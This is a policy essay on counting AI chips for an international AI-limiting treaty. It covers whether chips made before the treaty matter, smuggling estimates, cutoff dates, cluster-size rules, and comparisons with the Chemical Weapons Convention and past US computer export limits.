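Some researchers want to build verification into the chips themselves. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip with many small security blocks, each of which controls a simple but essential function, such as addition. Each block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence raises it, each operation lowers it by one, and the block stops its part of the chip when it runs out. To bypass the system, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control. Because the blocks are part of the chip's circuitry, nobody can add them to an A100 made in 2021.

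The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a simpler design in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Every high-performance data-centre AI chip would carry a hardened security module, which would disable the chip if its software was out of date or it lacked a required licence. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years of technical work to make the module secure enough.

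New chips are a sensible place to start, because a few factories make them and nobody has to search for them. But old chips keep working, so a plan that covers only new ones relies on the old ones becoming unimportant. According to MIRI's researchers, the full CNAS report estimates that producing secure chips might take about four years after development. Scher and Thiergart allow two to five years for the whole process, including the time for secure chips to "saturate" the world's stock.

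The claim that old chips stop mattering can only be about share. If the world's computing power keeps doubling every nine months, today's chips will supply 16% of it after two years and 1% after five, but they will still be nearly as powerful as they are now.

The calculation overstates the effect of these proposals because it assumes that every chip sold from today is secure. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that manufacturers are producing more and more chips without such features, and that the pool of hard-to-govern chips will keep growing until the features are developed. If development takes two years at the current rate of growth, the unsecured stock will rise from about 43 million H100-equivalents to 270 million before the first secure chip ships. Three years after that, unsecured chips will be down to 6% of the world total, but before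 subtracting those that have failed, they will still have about six times the computing power of all the AI chips in the world today.

Retrofitting could secure some of the old stock. Scher and Thiergart think it would take one to three years to add a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests fitting insecure chips with external devices, such as taps that intercept the data passing between them. But retrofitting only works on chips that can be found. Scher and colleagues point out that some plans therefore implicitly depend on locating existing chips but include no way to do so. Software updates have a similar weakness, because the owner of a hidden chip can decline to install them.

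### MIRI's case for counting the amount

In response to the dilution argument, Scher and colleagues accept that new chips may come to supply most of the world's computing power, but argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If a training run would produce something catastrophic no matter who carried it out, having a hundred million other chips in the world doesn't make it safer.

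Barnett (2026), one of the researchers behind the MIRI draft, notes in *The Closing Window* that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes a large share of it easy to track. The remainder could still undermine an agreement if it is enough for one large unmonitored training run.

He also points out that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. A hidden stock therefore needs to be large only during training. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, so a finished model is easy to copy, and a state that deleted every copy might be unable to prove it had done so.

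Share is also a less useful measure once the leader stops training larger models, as the MIRI draft requires. In a race, the leader stays ahead of the secret project by using its chips to train better models. Under the draft, the leader may use its declared chips to run existing models but not to train larger ones, so they no longer keep it ahead. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a project with a hundredth of the leader's computing power still needs just over four years to match what the leader could train at the start, but it then catches up because the leader has not advanced.

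Someone who thinks share matters could reply that the declared chips still deter cheating. If a state discovered a secret project, it could leave the agreement, return its much larger stock of chips to training and overtake the cheat. This might work for a government that mainly fears losing, if it found out in time. Scher and colleagues consider that leaders might have to choose between tolerating a covert project and leaving the agreement to build the same thing themselves. But they also say that nobody yet knows how to build it safely, and if they are right, winning the race would not help.

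The argument from amount also has a gap, because it doesn't establish how many hidden chips are too many. Scher and colleagues chose strict limits because, they say, nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. Someone who thinks the danger starts at 10^27 FLOP can accept the argument and still ignore 10,000 A100s, which would need about 25 years to complete a run of that size at 40% utilisation.

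### Which aims favour which measure

Share is the better measure for an agreement meant to preserve a balance between rivals. If the United States and China each agree to slow down on condition that neither gains an advantage, one side's hidden stock should be measured as a share of the other side's computing power, not the world's.

Small hidden stocks also matter little to rules on mass deployment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of requiring developers to test new frontier models for dangerous uses before deploying them on a large scale. A few thousand hidden chips can't serve hundreds of millions of users, so they can't seriously undermine the limit on deployment, but they may be enough to train an untested model. The paper limits its plan to uses of thousands of chips for several months. This threshold is based on amount, and the 10,000 A100s meet it.

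Only the amount of hidden compute matters for an agreement that tries to prevent anyone from creating a certain kind of model. Barnett thinks governments would need much the same monitoring to slow AI development or to require particular safety methods, at least if they want high confidence. A government that accepts less confidence, such as one that relies on making developers legally liable for harm, could tolerate more hidden chips.

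The MIRI draft is clearly meant to prevent a kind of model from being built, so the dilution argument is a poor reason to leave old chips out of its count. It is a better reason under a looser agreement between competitors who keep building models.

### How the agreement changes the share

Even where the hidden share is the right measure, it may not keep falling, because an agreement to limit AI might also limit production of new chips.

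Suppose hidden chips make up 5% of the world's computing power when an agreement starts. At the September 2026 total, that is about 2.15 million H100-equivalents. The table shows what happens to their share if nobody adds to the hidden stock and no chips fail.

| Production after the agreement | Hidden share after 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing, with the world total doubling every 9 months | 0.3% | 0.05% |
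| Stays at the level of the third quarter of 2026 | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Stops | 5% | 5% |
| Stops, and owners destroy half of the declared chips | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Stops, and owners destroy 90% of the declared chips | 34% | 34% |

The hidden stock is 2.15 million H100-equivalents in every row. If someone could gather a twentieth of it into one well-connected cluster, they could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in under five months at 40% utilisation.

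The first row describes a world in which the agreement does nothing to slow production, which is the world that the dilution argument assumes. It also assumes that no new chips leak into the hidden stock. If a fraction *ℓ* of new production leaks and the hidden share starts at *s*, the dilution formula gains a second term:

*s* × 2^(−*t*/*D*) + *ℓ* × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*D*))

If 1% of new chips leak, the hidden share falls from 5% to about 1.3% in three years. But the world's total computing power grows 16-fold over that time, so the hidden stock quadruples to 8.6 million H100-equivalents.

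Halting chip production would be technically feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, one company makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan produces nearly all advanced processors. Of the eight proposals they compared, the MIRI draft is one of two that would cap chip production. Demand might also fall, since nobody would need new chips for the training runs that the draft forbids.

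In the third row, the hidden share would probably increase slightly over time. If declared chips in constant use failed at 4% a year and hidden ones in dry storage at 1%, the hidden share would rise from 5% to 6.7% in ten years. Scher and colleagues expect a halt to last for decades if necessary.

The MIRI draft also requires a state that withdraws from the agreement to hand over its large clusters or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues considered the more drastic option of decommissioning all existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose instead to let the chips keep running existing models. If they had chosen decommissioning, the hidden stock would have been nearly all the AI computing power left in the world.

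A strict agreement therefore removes the dilution that its supporters might have counted on to make hidden chips unimportant.

### How accurate does the count need to be?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has proposed a much simpler deal than MIRI's, in which the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reaches some level of capability. Inspectors can confirm that a chip has been destroyed far more easily than they can confirm what a working chip is doing. Greenblatt thinks a well-run comprehensive agreement would be better, because it would let people keep using the chips for safety research and ordinary business.

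His deal still requires each side to know how many chips the other has. He expects intelligence agencies to get within 5% of the true number, which he considers enough for a minimal version of the deal. One reason is that he thinks states will not seriously try to hide chips until late, so normal business records will exist.

According to one reply, how accurate the count must be depends on how many chips the two sides want to destroy. If the plan is to destroy 90% of a rival's chips but the count misses 5% of them, the rival keeps the intended 10% plus the missing 5%, which is 50% more than intended.

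The general formula is simple. If the count misses a fraction *m* of the chips and the owner destroys a fraction *d* of those counted, the fraction left is

(1 − *d*)(1 − *m*) + *m* = (1 − *d*) + *d* × *m*

The reply's 15% is slightly too high under this formula, because the owner also keeps a tenth of a smaller counted stock.

| Counted chips destroyed | Meant to remain | Actually remain if the count misses 5% | Excess over the plan |
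|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 76.3% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 45% |
| 99% | 1% | 6% | 495% |

Greenblatt and his critic can both be right. A 5% error hardly affects a deal to destroy a quarter of the chips, but it ruins a deal to destroy nearly all of them. It should also worry people who care only about the balance between rivals. If two countries start with equal stocks and only one hides 5%, a 90% cut to declared stocks leaves the cheat with 45% more computing power than its rival.

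A fixed percentage error also covers more chips as the world total grows. An error of 5% is about 2 million H100-equivalents today and would be 34 million after three more years of growth at the current rate. Rapid production would make the old hidden chips a smaller share of the total, but the total count would become less precise in absolute terms.

The critic also doubted that governments could get within 5%, and gave Huawei as an example. SemiAnalysis's and Bloomberg's estimates of its 2025 AI chip output differ by 50%. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites reports that Huawei was aiming for 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips that year. If the lower estimate was near that target, the two differ by about 200,000 chips. China might know the true figure, but the United States would have to decide whether to believe it. China might not trust production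 records from American companies either.

### How many chips are untraced?

Most estimates of the untraced stock are estimates of chips smuggled into China, but smuggled and untraced chips only partly overlap. The Chinese government may know who holds many of the smuggled chips, and some untraced chips elsewhere belong to small companies or armed forces that broke no rules.

The bottom of MIRI's range of 100,000 to 1 million smuggled H100s now looks too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in indictments and investigative reporting alone. Allowing for undetected smuggling, it estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million reached China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's computing power at that date but roughly a third of China's.

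In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reported a still higher estimate. SemiAnalysis believes that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, not counting the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. SemiAnalysis did not publish the number of chips. If the figure covers only the chips' power, it is enough for 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million B200s, which would amount to 3.4 million H100-equivalents in the case of the B200s. If it includes the rest of each server, the total could be as low as 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Some of the difference from Epoch's estimate may reflect nearly another year of smuggling.

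Other evidence covers only part of the trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. At $25,000 a chip, the gap would pay for at most about 130,000 H100s. American officials believe China has smuggled in more than 115,000 restricted processors, according to a Bloomberg report described in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. This minimum is based on the capacity of data centres under construction in western China.

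Shipping records reveal very little about chip smuggling. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found only $13.4 million of A100s, H100s and related chips moving through Vietnam, India and Malaysia in a suspicious pattern between 2022 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. That is enough to buy about 500 H100s. C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chips, and smugglers have good reason to leave the names out.

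Smugglers can also deceive auditors who inspect the hardware. In one American case, people connected with the server maker Supermicro allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen the serial-number stickers on real servers, then put the stickers on dummies. The real servers went to China. An inspector who checked the dummies' serial numbers against sales records would have found that they matched.

For their worldwide estimate, Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch's ownership data, which trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. (The figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, since they match Epoch's other totals.) Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the remaining chips to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million, or 5%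 of the total. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 1 million unaccounted-for H100-equivalents is a judgement rather than a calculation, and the data behind it are fragile. In April 2026, Epoch AI, which maintains the best public database, corrected a mistake in how it subtracted Oracle's chips. The mistake had inflated the category for other owners by about 1 million H100-equivalents, as much as the entire unaccounted-for stock.

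### How much of the untraced stock is old?

Very little of the smuggled computing power probably comes from A100s. Nvidia's sales of A100s and A800s from 2022 onwards come to about 0.32 million H100-equivalents, half of Epoch's median estimate for smuggling. Even if smugglers had taken every one, the other half would have to come from other chips. The American export ban came when the H100 was about to replace the A100, so smugglers have been able to choose newer chips almost from the start.

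Reports of individual cases fit this. Chinese buyers reportedly acquired $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips in three months of 2025, and the B200 was the most sought-after model. Prosecutors in Taiwan accuse nine people of arranging illegal exports of 130 servers containing B300s; 74 of the servers reached China. At eight chips per server, those 74 servers have about half the computing power of the 10,000 undeclared A100s.

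The smuggled H100s became old only in 2026, when Nvidia began shipping Rubin, and they still run as fast as they did before. The stock also keeps growing. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. If those were mostly H100s, the median is around 2.6% of the computing power sold worldwide that year. Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025 is about 3% of all sales. The estimates use different methods and have very wide ranges, but they don't suggest that the smuggled share is shrinking. If smugglers kept taking 3% of production, the hidden share would settle at 3% however fast the industry grew.

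Barnett expects that states might also stockpile chips if they saw a ban coming, to keep some unmonitored computing power after it took effect. A government doing this in 2027 would have little reason to buy A100s. It would hide the newest chips it could get, and a rule that excluded all chips made before the treaty would exclude those too.

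## How far back would a count of chips have to go?

A cutoff on the day a treaty starts would exempt every chip that exists now, while a cutoff in 2017 would require inspectors to trace V100s through several owners. We can calculate which date to choose, and although some of the inputs are guesses, the calculation shows which guesses affect the result.

How far back a count must go also depends on what the cutoff does. Under a mild cutoff, owners must still declare their old chips, but inspectors don't search for missing ones. A more drastic cutoff exempts old chips altogether, so nobody has to declare them.

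### From a tolerable amount to a date

For the mild version, the steps are:

1. Set the largest hidden cluster that the treaty can tolerate, *L*, in H100-equivalents.
2. For each year of sale, estimate how much computing power was sold, what share of it is untraced and what share still works.
3. Convert everything to H100-equivalents.
4. Start by counting only the newest chips, then extend the count back a year at a time until the largest cluster that could be hidden among the older chips is smaller than *L*.

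In symbols, if the count starts with chips sold in year *c*, the largest hidden cluster is

*q* × Σ *S*ᵧ × *u* × (1 − *f*)^(2026 − *y*), added up over every year *y* before *c*

Here *S*ᵧ is the computing power sold in year *y*, *u* is the untraced share, *f* is the annual failure rate and *q* is the largest part of the untraced stock that one owner could bring together.

The limit *L* depends on the training run that the treaty is meant to prevent. At 40% utilisation, one H100 does about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. A strict limit might stop anyone from secretly reaching the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP within a year, which would make *L* 80 H100-equivalents, or about 250 A100s. A loose limit might only stop anyone from secretly matching Grok 4's training run, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in the same time. *L* would then be 40,000 H100-equivalents, or about 127,000 A100s.

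The sales figures from 2022 onwards are the estimates used earlier to work out dilution. The total for sales before 2022 is the same guess of 0.5 million H100-equivalents. The table divides that total between years using Epoch AI's finding that the computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019. It also applies this rate to years before 2019, which the finding does not cover.

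The other inputs are assumptions: an untraced share of 5%, in line with Koopmanschap and Barten's judgement, and a failure rate of 4% a year. There is no evidence for the 10% value of *q*.

| Count starts with chips sold in | Older computing power still working (H100-equivalents) | Untraced part (5%) | Largest hidden cluster (10% of that) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5,000 | 260 | 26 |
| 2018 | 12,000 | 610 | 61 |
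| 2019 | 29,000 | 1,400 | 140 |
| 2020 | 69,000 | 3,500 | 350 |
| 2021 | 170,000 | 8,300 | 830 |
| 2022 | 400,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 2023 | 630,000 | 32,000 | 3,200 |
| 2024 | 1.8 million | 89,000 | 8,900 |
| 2025 | 6.7 million | 330,000 | 33,000 |
| 2026 | 20 million | 1 million | 100,000 |

Under the loose limit, the count can start with chips sold in 2025. Under the strict limit, it has to go back to 2018.

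The 10,000 undeclared A100s provide a check on these numbers. After five years at a 4% failure rate, the surviving chips supply about 2,600 H100-equivalents. That is 13% of the table's allowance for untraced computing power from before 2022, so the 10% assumption is too low if this stock exists. The A100s are far below the loose limit but 32 times the strict one.

### Which assumptions matter

Errors in the inputs have a fairly small effect on the cutoff dates because sales grew so fast. If 20% of chips were untraced instead of 5%, the loose cutoff would move from 2025 to 2024 and the strict one from 2018 to 2016. Raising the failure rate from 4% to 9% would change neither date.

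The choice of limit matters far more than how long GPUs last. The loose limit is 500 times the strict one, and the two limits give dates seven years apart. How far back a count must go therefore depends mostly on which training runs are considered dangerous.

Under the drastic version of the cutoff, owners don't have to declare old chips, so all of those chips are unmonitored, not just 5%. With the same 10% assumption, this moves the loose cutoff back from 2025 to 2022, and the strict one to before 2017.

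A count would probably not need to go back further than about 2017, when Nvidia released the V100, its first data-centre GPU with circuits dedicated to multiplying grids of numbers. Its predecessor, the P100, has a peak 16-bit speed of about 21 trillion FLOP per second, so matching 80 H100s would take about 3,700 of them. A state could do that, but it would be an impractical way to cheat.

### The date does not stay put

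Whether the cutoff for counting old chips moves forward with time depends on the kind of limit. People who expect old chips to stop mattering usually assume that it does.

If the treaty allows a fixed share of the world's computing power to go uncounted, the allowed amount grows with the total. At the current growth rate, the cutoff date for the count can move forward by about a year every year.

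If the treaty tolerates a fixed amount of hardware, only chip failures would move the cutoff forward. If 4% of chips fail each year, the strict cutoff would move forward by about 18 days a year.

If the treaty is meant to prevent a fixed level of capability, the cutoff has to move back in time as algorithms improve. Suppose better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for that capability to a third each year. The tolerable amount of hardware then also falls to a third each year, and the strict cutoff has to move back by about 15 months every year, even after allowing for failures. It would soon pass the V100, and after that there would be little point in having a cutoff.

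### Where Epoch starts, and why

Epoch AI starts its Nvidia data in 2022. It says this should capture a very large majority of the existing stock, because chips probably last three to six years and sales have grown quickly. Its data for other makers start later, in 2023 for Google and 2024 for most of the rest, mainly because it has less information about earlier years.

The first reason is doubtful. A lifespan of three to six years is shorter than the published failure rates suggest, although it may be a fair guess at how long the first owner keeps a chip. But Epoch AI's argument doesn't depend on that reason. Epoch points out on its sales pages that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever.

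An estimate of the world's total can sensibly start in 2022, since earlier chips make up about 1% of it. The recent chips that Epoch omits could easily add up to more. Epoch leaves out gaming GPUs, treats sales of Nvidia's lower-grade L40 as zero and does not track makers such as Intel, Cerebras and Microsoft, which it thinks together supply less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

The same dataset is incomplete as a starting point for a treaty's chip count. Nvidia began shipping the A100 in June 2020, but the dataset omits the first year and a half of A100 sales, including the 10,000 chips bought in 2021. Anyone who subtracted declared chips from Epoch's total to see how many were unaccounted for would miss them.

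### MIRI's "previous few years"

Scher and colleagues would also look mainly at recent sales. They want records covering "the previous few years" from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. Authorities would compare these records with what owners declare.

But the MIRI draft requires anyone who owns more than 16 H100-equivalents to declare them, however old the chips are. Its only age-related limit is indirect, since it defines AI chips as a subset of chips made with a 28-nanometre process or a finer one. Factories have used that process since about 2011, so the definition goes far enough back to include the K20X GPUs in Titan.

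So the duty goes back about 15 years, but the proposed sales records go back only a few. If "a few" means three and the treaty starts in 2027, the records would begin in 2024, after Nvidia had sold nearly all its A100s. The owner of the 10,000 A100s would be breaking the rules, but the sales records would give inspectors no reason to suspect it. The simplest fix is to ask for records back to the A100's launch.

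MIRI may have chosen the shorter period because it expects chips to be short-lived. The website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a related treaty text that puts the life cycle of AI chips at "typically only a few years". The text uses this to justify looser rules for selling chips than for selling the machines that make them. That distinction is sound because a factory can keep producing chips for years, but a few years is a poor estimate of how long a hidden chip keeps working.

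### Storing chips until they are useless

Baker considers what happens when a chip leaves the count. In his sketch of how inspectors could verify chip declarations, which he says is not a policy proposal, an owner might claim to have melted chips down but secretly keep them. Inspectors could watch the destruction, or the rules could require owners to store chips for a set period before destroying them, so that the chips would be "unusable or obsolete" by then.

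Chips would have to be stored for an extremely long time to become unusable. If 1% of stored chips fail each year, the 10,000 A100s would take about 365 years to fall below the strict limit. Even at a 4% annual failure rate, they would take 90 years.

Chips are easier to make obsolete if "obsolete" means outclassed by newer chips. If the world's computing power keeps growing at its current rate, a stock of chips kept in a guarded store for five years would fall to about 1% of its present share of that power. Baker's idea therefore suits a treaty between rivals who worry about falling behind, but not one that bans training runs of a certain size.

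Baker's sketch also covers only "cutting-edge" AI chips, and he doesn't specify which types those are. If the term means the best chips currently on sale, a chip drops out of the count when something better appears, even though it can do as much as before. He could avoid this by keeping every chip in the count once it has entered, but the count would still miss chips that were already old when the treaty started.

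### Date, chip speed or cluster size

A treaty could count chips above a certain speed, or clusters above a certain size, instead of using a cutoff date.

The American export rules on AI chips set their main threshold by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Since October 2022 that threshold has been 4,800. An A100 only just exceeds it, with a TPP of 4,992, while an H100 has a TPP of 15,824.

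The next table applies three possible rules to the same chips. The cluster rule comes from the MIRI draft and covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 gigabytes of memory.

| Chips | Sold since 2022? | TPP of 4,800 or more? | Cluster over MIRI's limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s bought in 2021, in one building | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same A100s, 16 to a site | No | Yes | No |
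| 1,000 H20s bought in 2024, in one building | Yes | No | Yes |
| 200 V100s bought in 2018, in one room | No | No | Yes |
| 8 H100s bought in 2023, in an office | Yes | Yes | No |

A cutoff date is the easiest rule to apply to sales records, because every invoice is dated. But it doesn't depend on what a chip can do, and a cheat who knows the date in advance can buy chips just before it. Inspectors who find an unlabelled chip may also struggle to prove when it was sold, though the model number sets an earliest possible date.

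A speed limit follows capability more closely, but it applies to each chip separately, regardless of how many an owner has. For example, Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, has a TPP of 2,368, about half the American threshold. According to Epoch AI, analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s in 2024. Together they have the computing power of about 150,000 H100s, nearly 2,000 times the strict limit, although each chip is below the threshold. The American government restricted the H20 separately in April 2025.

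Limiting the speed of each chip doesn't limit the total speed an owner can assemble, because *n* chips with speed *s* have a combined speed of *n* × *s*. Many slow chips work together less efficiently than a few fast ones, but an owner can partly make up for that by buying more. Lowering the speed limit enough to cover every useful chip would also cover gaming PCs.

Cluster size is the best measure of what an owner can do, and the chips' age doesn't affect it. Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a job, or sit in servers connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres.

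The draft is weakest on small quantities of chips. It does not require registration of "loose" chips, those outside any large cluster, because Scher and colleagues don't expect many to be unaccounted for once authorities have catalogued the clusters. States need only make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. Three A100s come to 0.95, so if the rule applies to each sale separately, someone could buy 10,000 A100s three at a time and states would not have to monitor any of the sales. The threshold should be lower for old chips or apply to each buyer's total purchases.

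The memory limit has the opposite fault with very old hardware. A K20X has 6 gigabytes of memory, so 214 of them exceed the limit even though together they have less computing power than two H100s. A university with a storeroom of retired GPUs might have to declare them, which would be a nuisance. A treaty could avoid this by exempting chips below some very low speed, without also exempting the V100.

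### What it costs to go further back

The further back a count goes, the less computing power it adds for each chip traced. Tracing a V100 takes at least as much work as tracing a B300, but a V100 has only a twentieth of the computing power. If all the chips sold in 2020 and 2021 were A100s and all those sold in 2018 and 2019 were V100s, the guesses behind the cutoff table imply that about 1.5 million chips from those four years still work. Tracing them would mean going through a lot of invoices to account for less than 1% of the world's computing power.

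The invoices may not exist, either. American export rules generally require companies to keep records of a sale abroad for five years, so an exporter could lawfully have thrown away the paperwork for a 2021 sale by now. Nvidia may well keep its records for longer, but a distributor that went bankrupt in 2023 probably didn't. Even company-level data are less complete for earlier years. For 2022, Epoch had to estimate how Nvidia's data-centre revenue divided between chips and networking equipment, because Nvidia did not publish the split.

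Old chips have also had more time to change hands, and their original owners were a different mix. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles data on 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and describes a shift from scientific tools to industrial machines, with companies taking a growing share. A count of older chips therefore involves more universities and public laboratories than a count of recent ones, which can begin with a few very large firms.

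This partly helps inspectors, since public institutions tend to document what they buy. Scher and colleagues expect records of academic purchases to be readily available to national authorities. Inspectors are more likely to lose track of chips once a laboratory sells its old servers to a dealer.

If the aim is an accurate world total, effort is better spent on recent chips. Epoch's first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2, published in January 2026, was 2.5 million chips. Amazon then disclosed 1.4 million. The difference equals about 0.7 million H100-equivalents, more than the combined compute of all working pre-2022 chips in the cutoff table.

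Searching for hidden clusters by size makes more sense than searching by age. Scher and colleagues give rough times for registering clusters after a treaty starts: the first day for those of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, day 10 for 1,000, day 100 for 100, and the second year for 16. The last is later than the 120-day deadline in their own draft. They rate sales records as very useful to national authorities for clusters of 1,000 or more, but only somewhat useful for 100 or fewer. A search in that order would reach a hidden building full of A100s long before an office with a few new B300s.

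This suggests different cutoffs for different tasks. Requiring owners to declare old chips costs inspectors little, so that requirement needs no cutoff date. Tracing sales is expensive, and going back to mid-2020 would cover the A100 but not the V100. Under the strict limit, that leaves a gap from 2018 to 2020, which inspectors would have to close by looking for clusters instead of tracing sales.

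### Old chemical weapons

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has separate rules for old weapons. Article II counts weapons as old if they were made before 1925, whatever their condition, or if they were made between 1925 and 1946 and have deteriorated too much to be used as chemical weapons. The convention does not relax its rules for weapons made after 1946, however old they are.

States must still declare the old weapons they know about, reporting their location, type, quantity and condition, and inspectors check that the weapons fit the definition. A state may then treat those made before 1925 as toxic waste. It must destroy the others much as it would any chemical weapon, though the treaty's executive council can relax the deadline. If a state discovers old weapons later, it has 180 days to report them.

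The convention also has true cutoff dates. A state may choose not to declare weapons it buried on its own territory before 1977, as long as they stay buried, or weapons it dumped at sea before 1985.

For chips, the most useful part is the middle group. The negotiators required evidence of a 1930 shell's condition rather than assuming it had become harmless. Under the same approach, an owner could remove one of the A100s from the count by showing inspectors that it was dead, but not by citing its age alone. The 180-day rule is also worth copying, since a university that finds a forgotten cluster in its basement needs a way to report it without being treated as a cheat.

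The comparison fails because the chips are much newer than the weapons and deteriorate less in storage. The negotiators chose cutoff dates 47 and 68 years before the signing, and leaking shells are dangerous to dig up and hard to use. The A100 is only six years old, and one that has spent five years in a dry warehouse probably works. If a treaty extended the exemption for buried weapons to stored chips, it would help cheats, because an owner could plug the chips in again within days.

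### American limits on exporting computers

The United States has already tried to control computer exports by speed. From 1996, American companies needed a licence to sell a computer to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia if it could do more than 7,000 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The limit for military buyers was 2,000. The government kept raising these limits as ordinary computers caught up with them. In 2000 it set a single limit of 28,000 for both kinds of buyer, then raised it to 85,000 in January 2001 and to 190,000 in early 2002, 27 times the civilian limit of 1996. In 2006 it replaced MTOPS with a different measure.

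This seems to support the idea that old hardware stops mattering. A computer that needed a licence in 1996 was ordinary by 2002, and controlling it would have meant controlling office equipment. Any fixed speed limit for AI chips could come under the same pressure, especially if chipmakers want to sell newer chips.

But the 1996 computer could still do every calculation that had worried officials in 1996. The government had decided that it could no longer keep such machines from other countries, not that they were harmless. The limits also applied to each machine separately. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the American government for Congress, called the system ineffective, partly because buyers could exceed the limit by linking many uncontrolled computers.

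The comparison with a chip count is weak in other ways. Export controls apply to new sales and are meant to preserve a lead over other countries, so their limits naturally rise with the state of the art. A count applies to chips that people already own and lets them keep using declared chips for permitted work, so there is less commercial pressure to exempt a chip from a declaration than from a sales ban. And if better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a dangerous model, a treaty based on absolute capacity would have to lower its limits while an export authority would be raising them.
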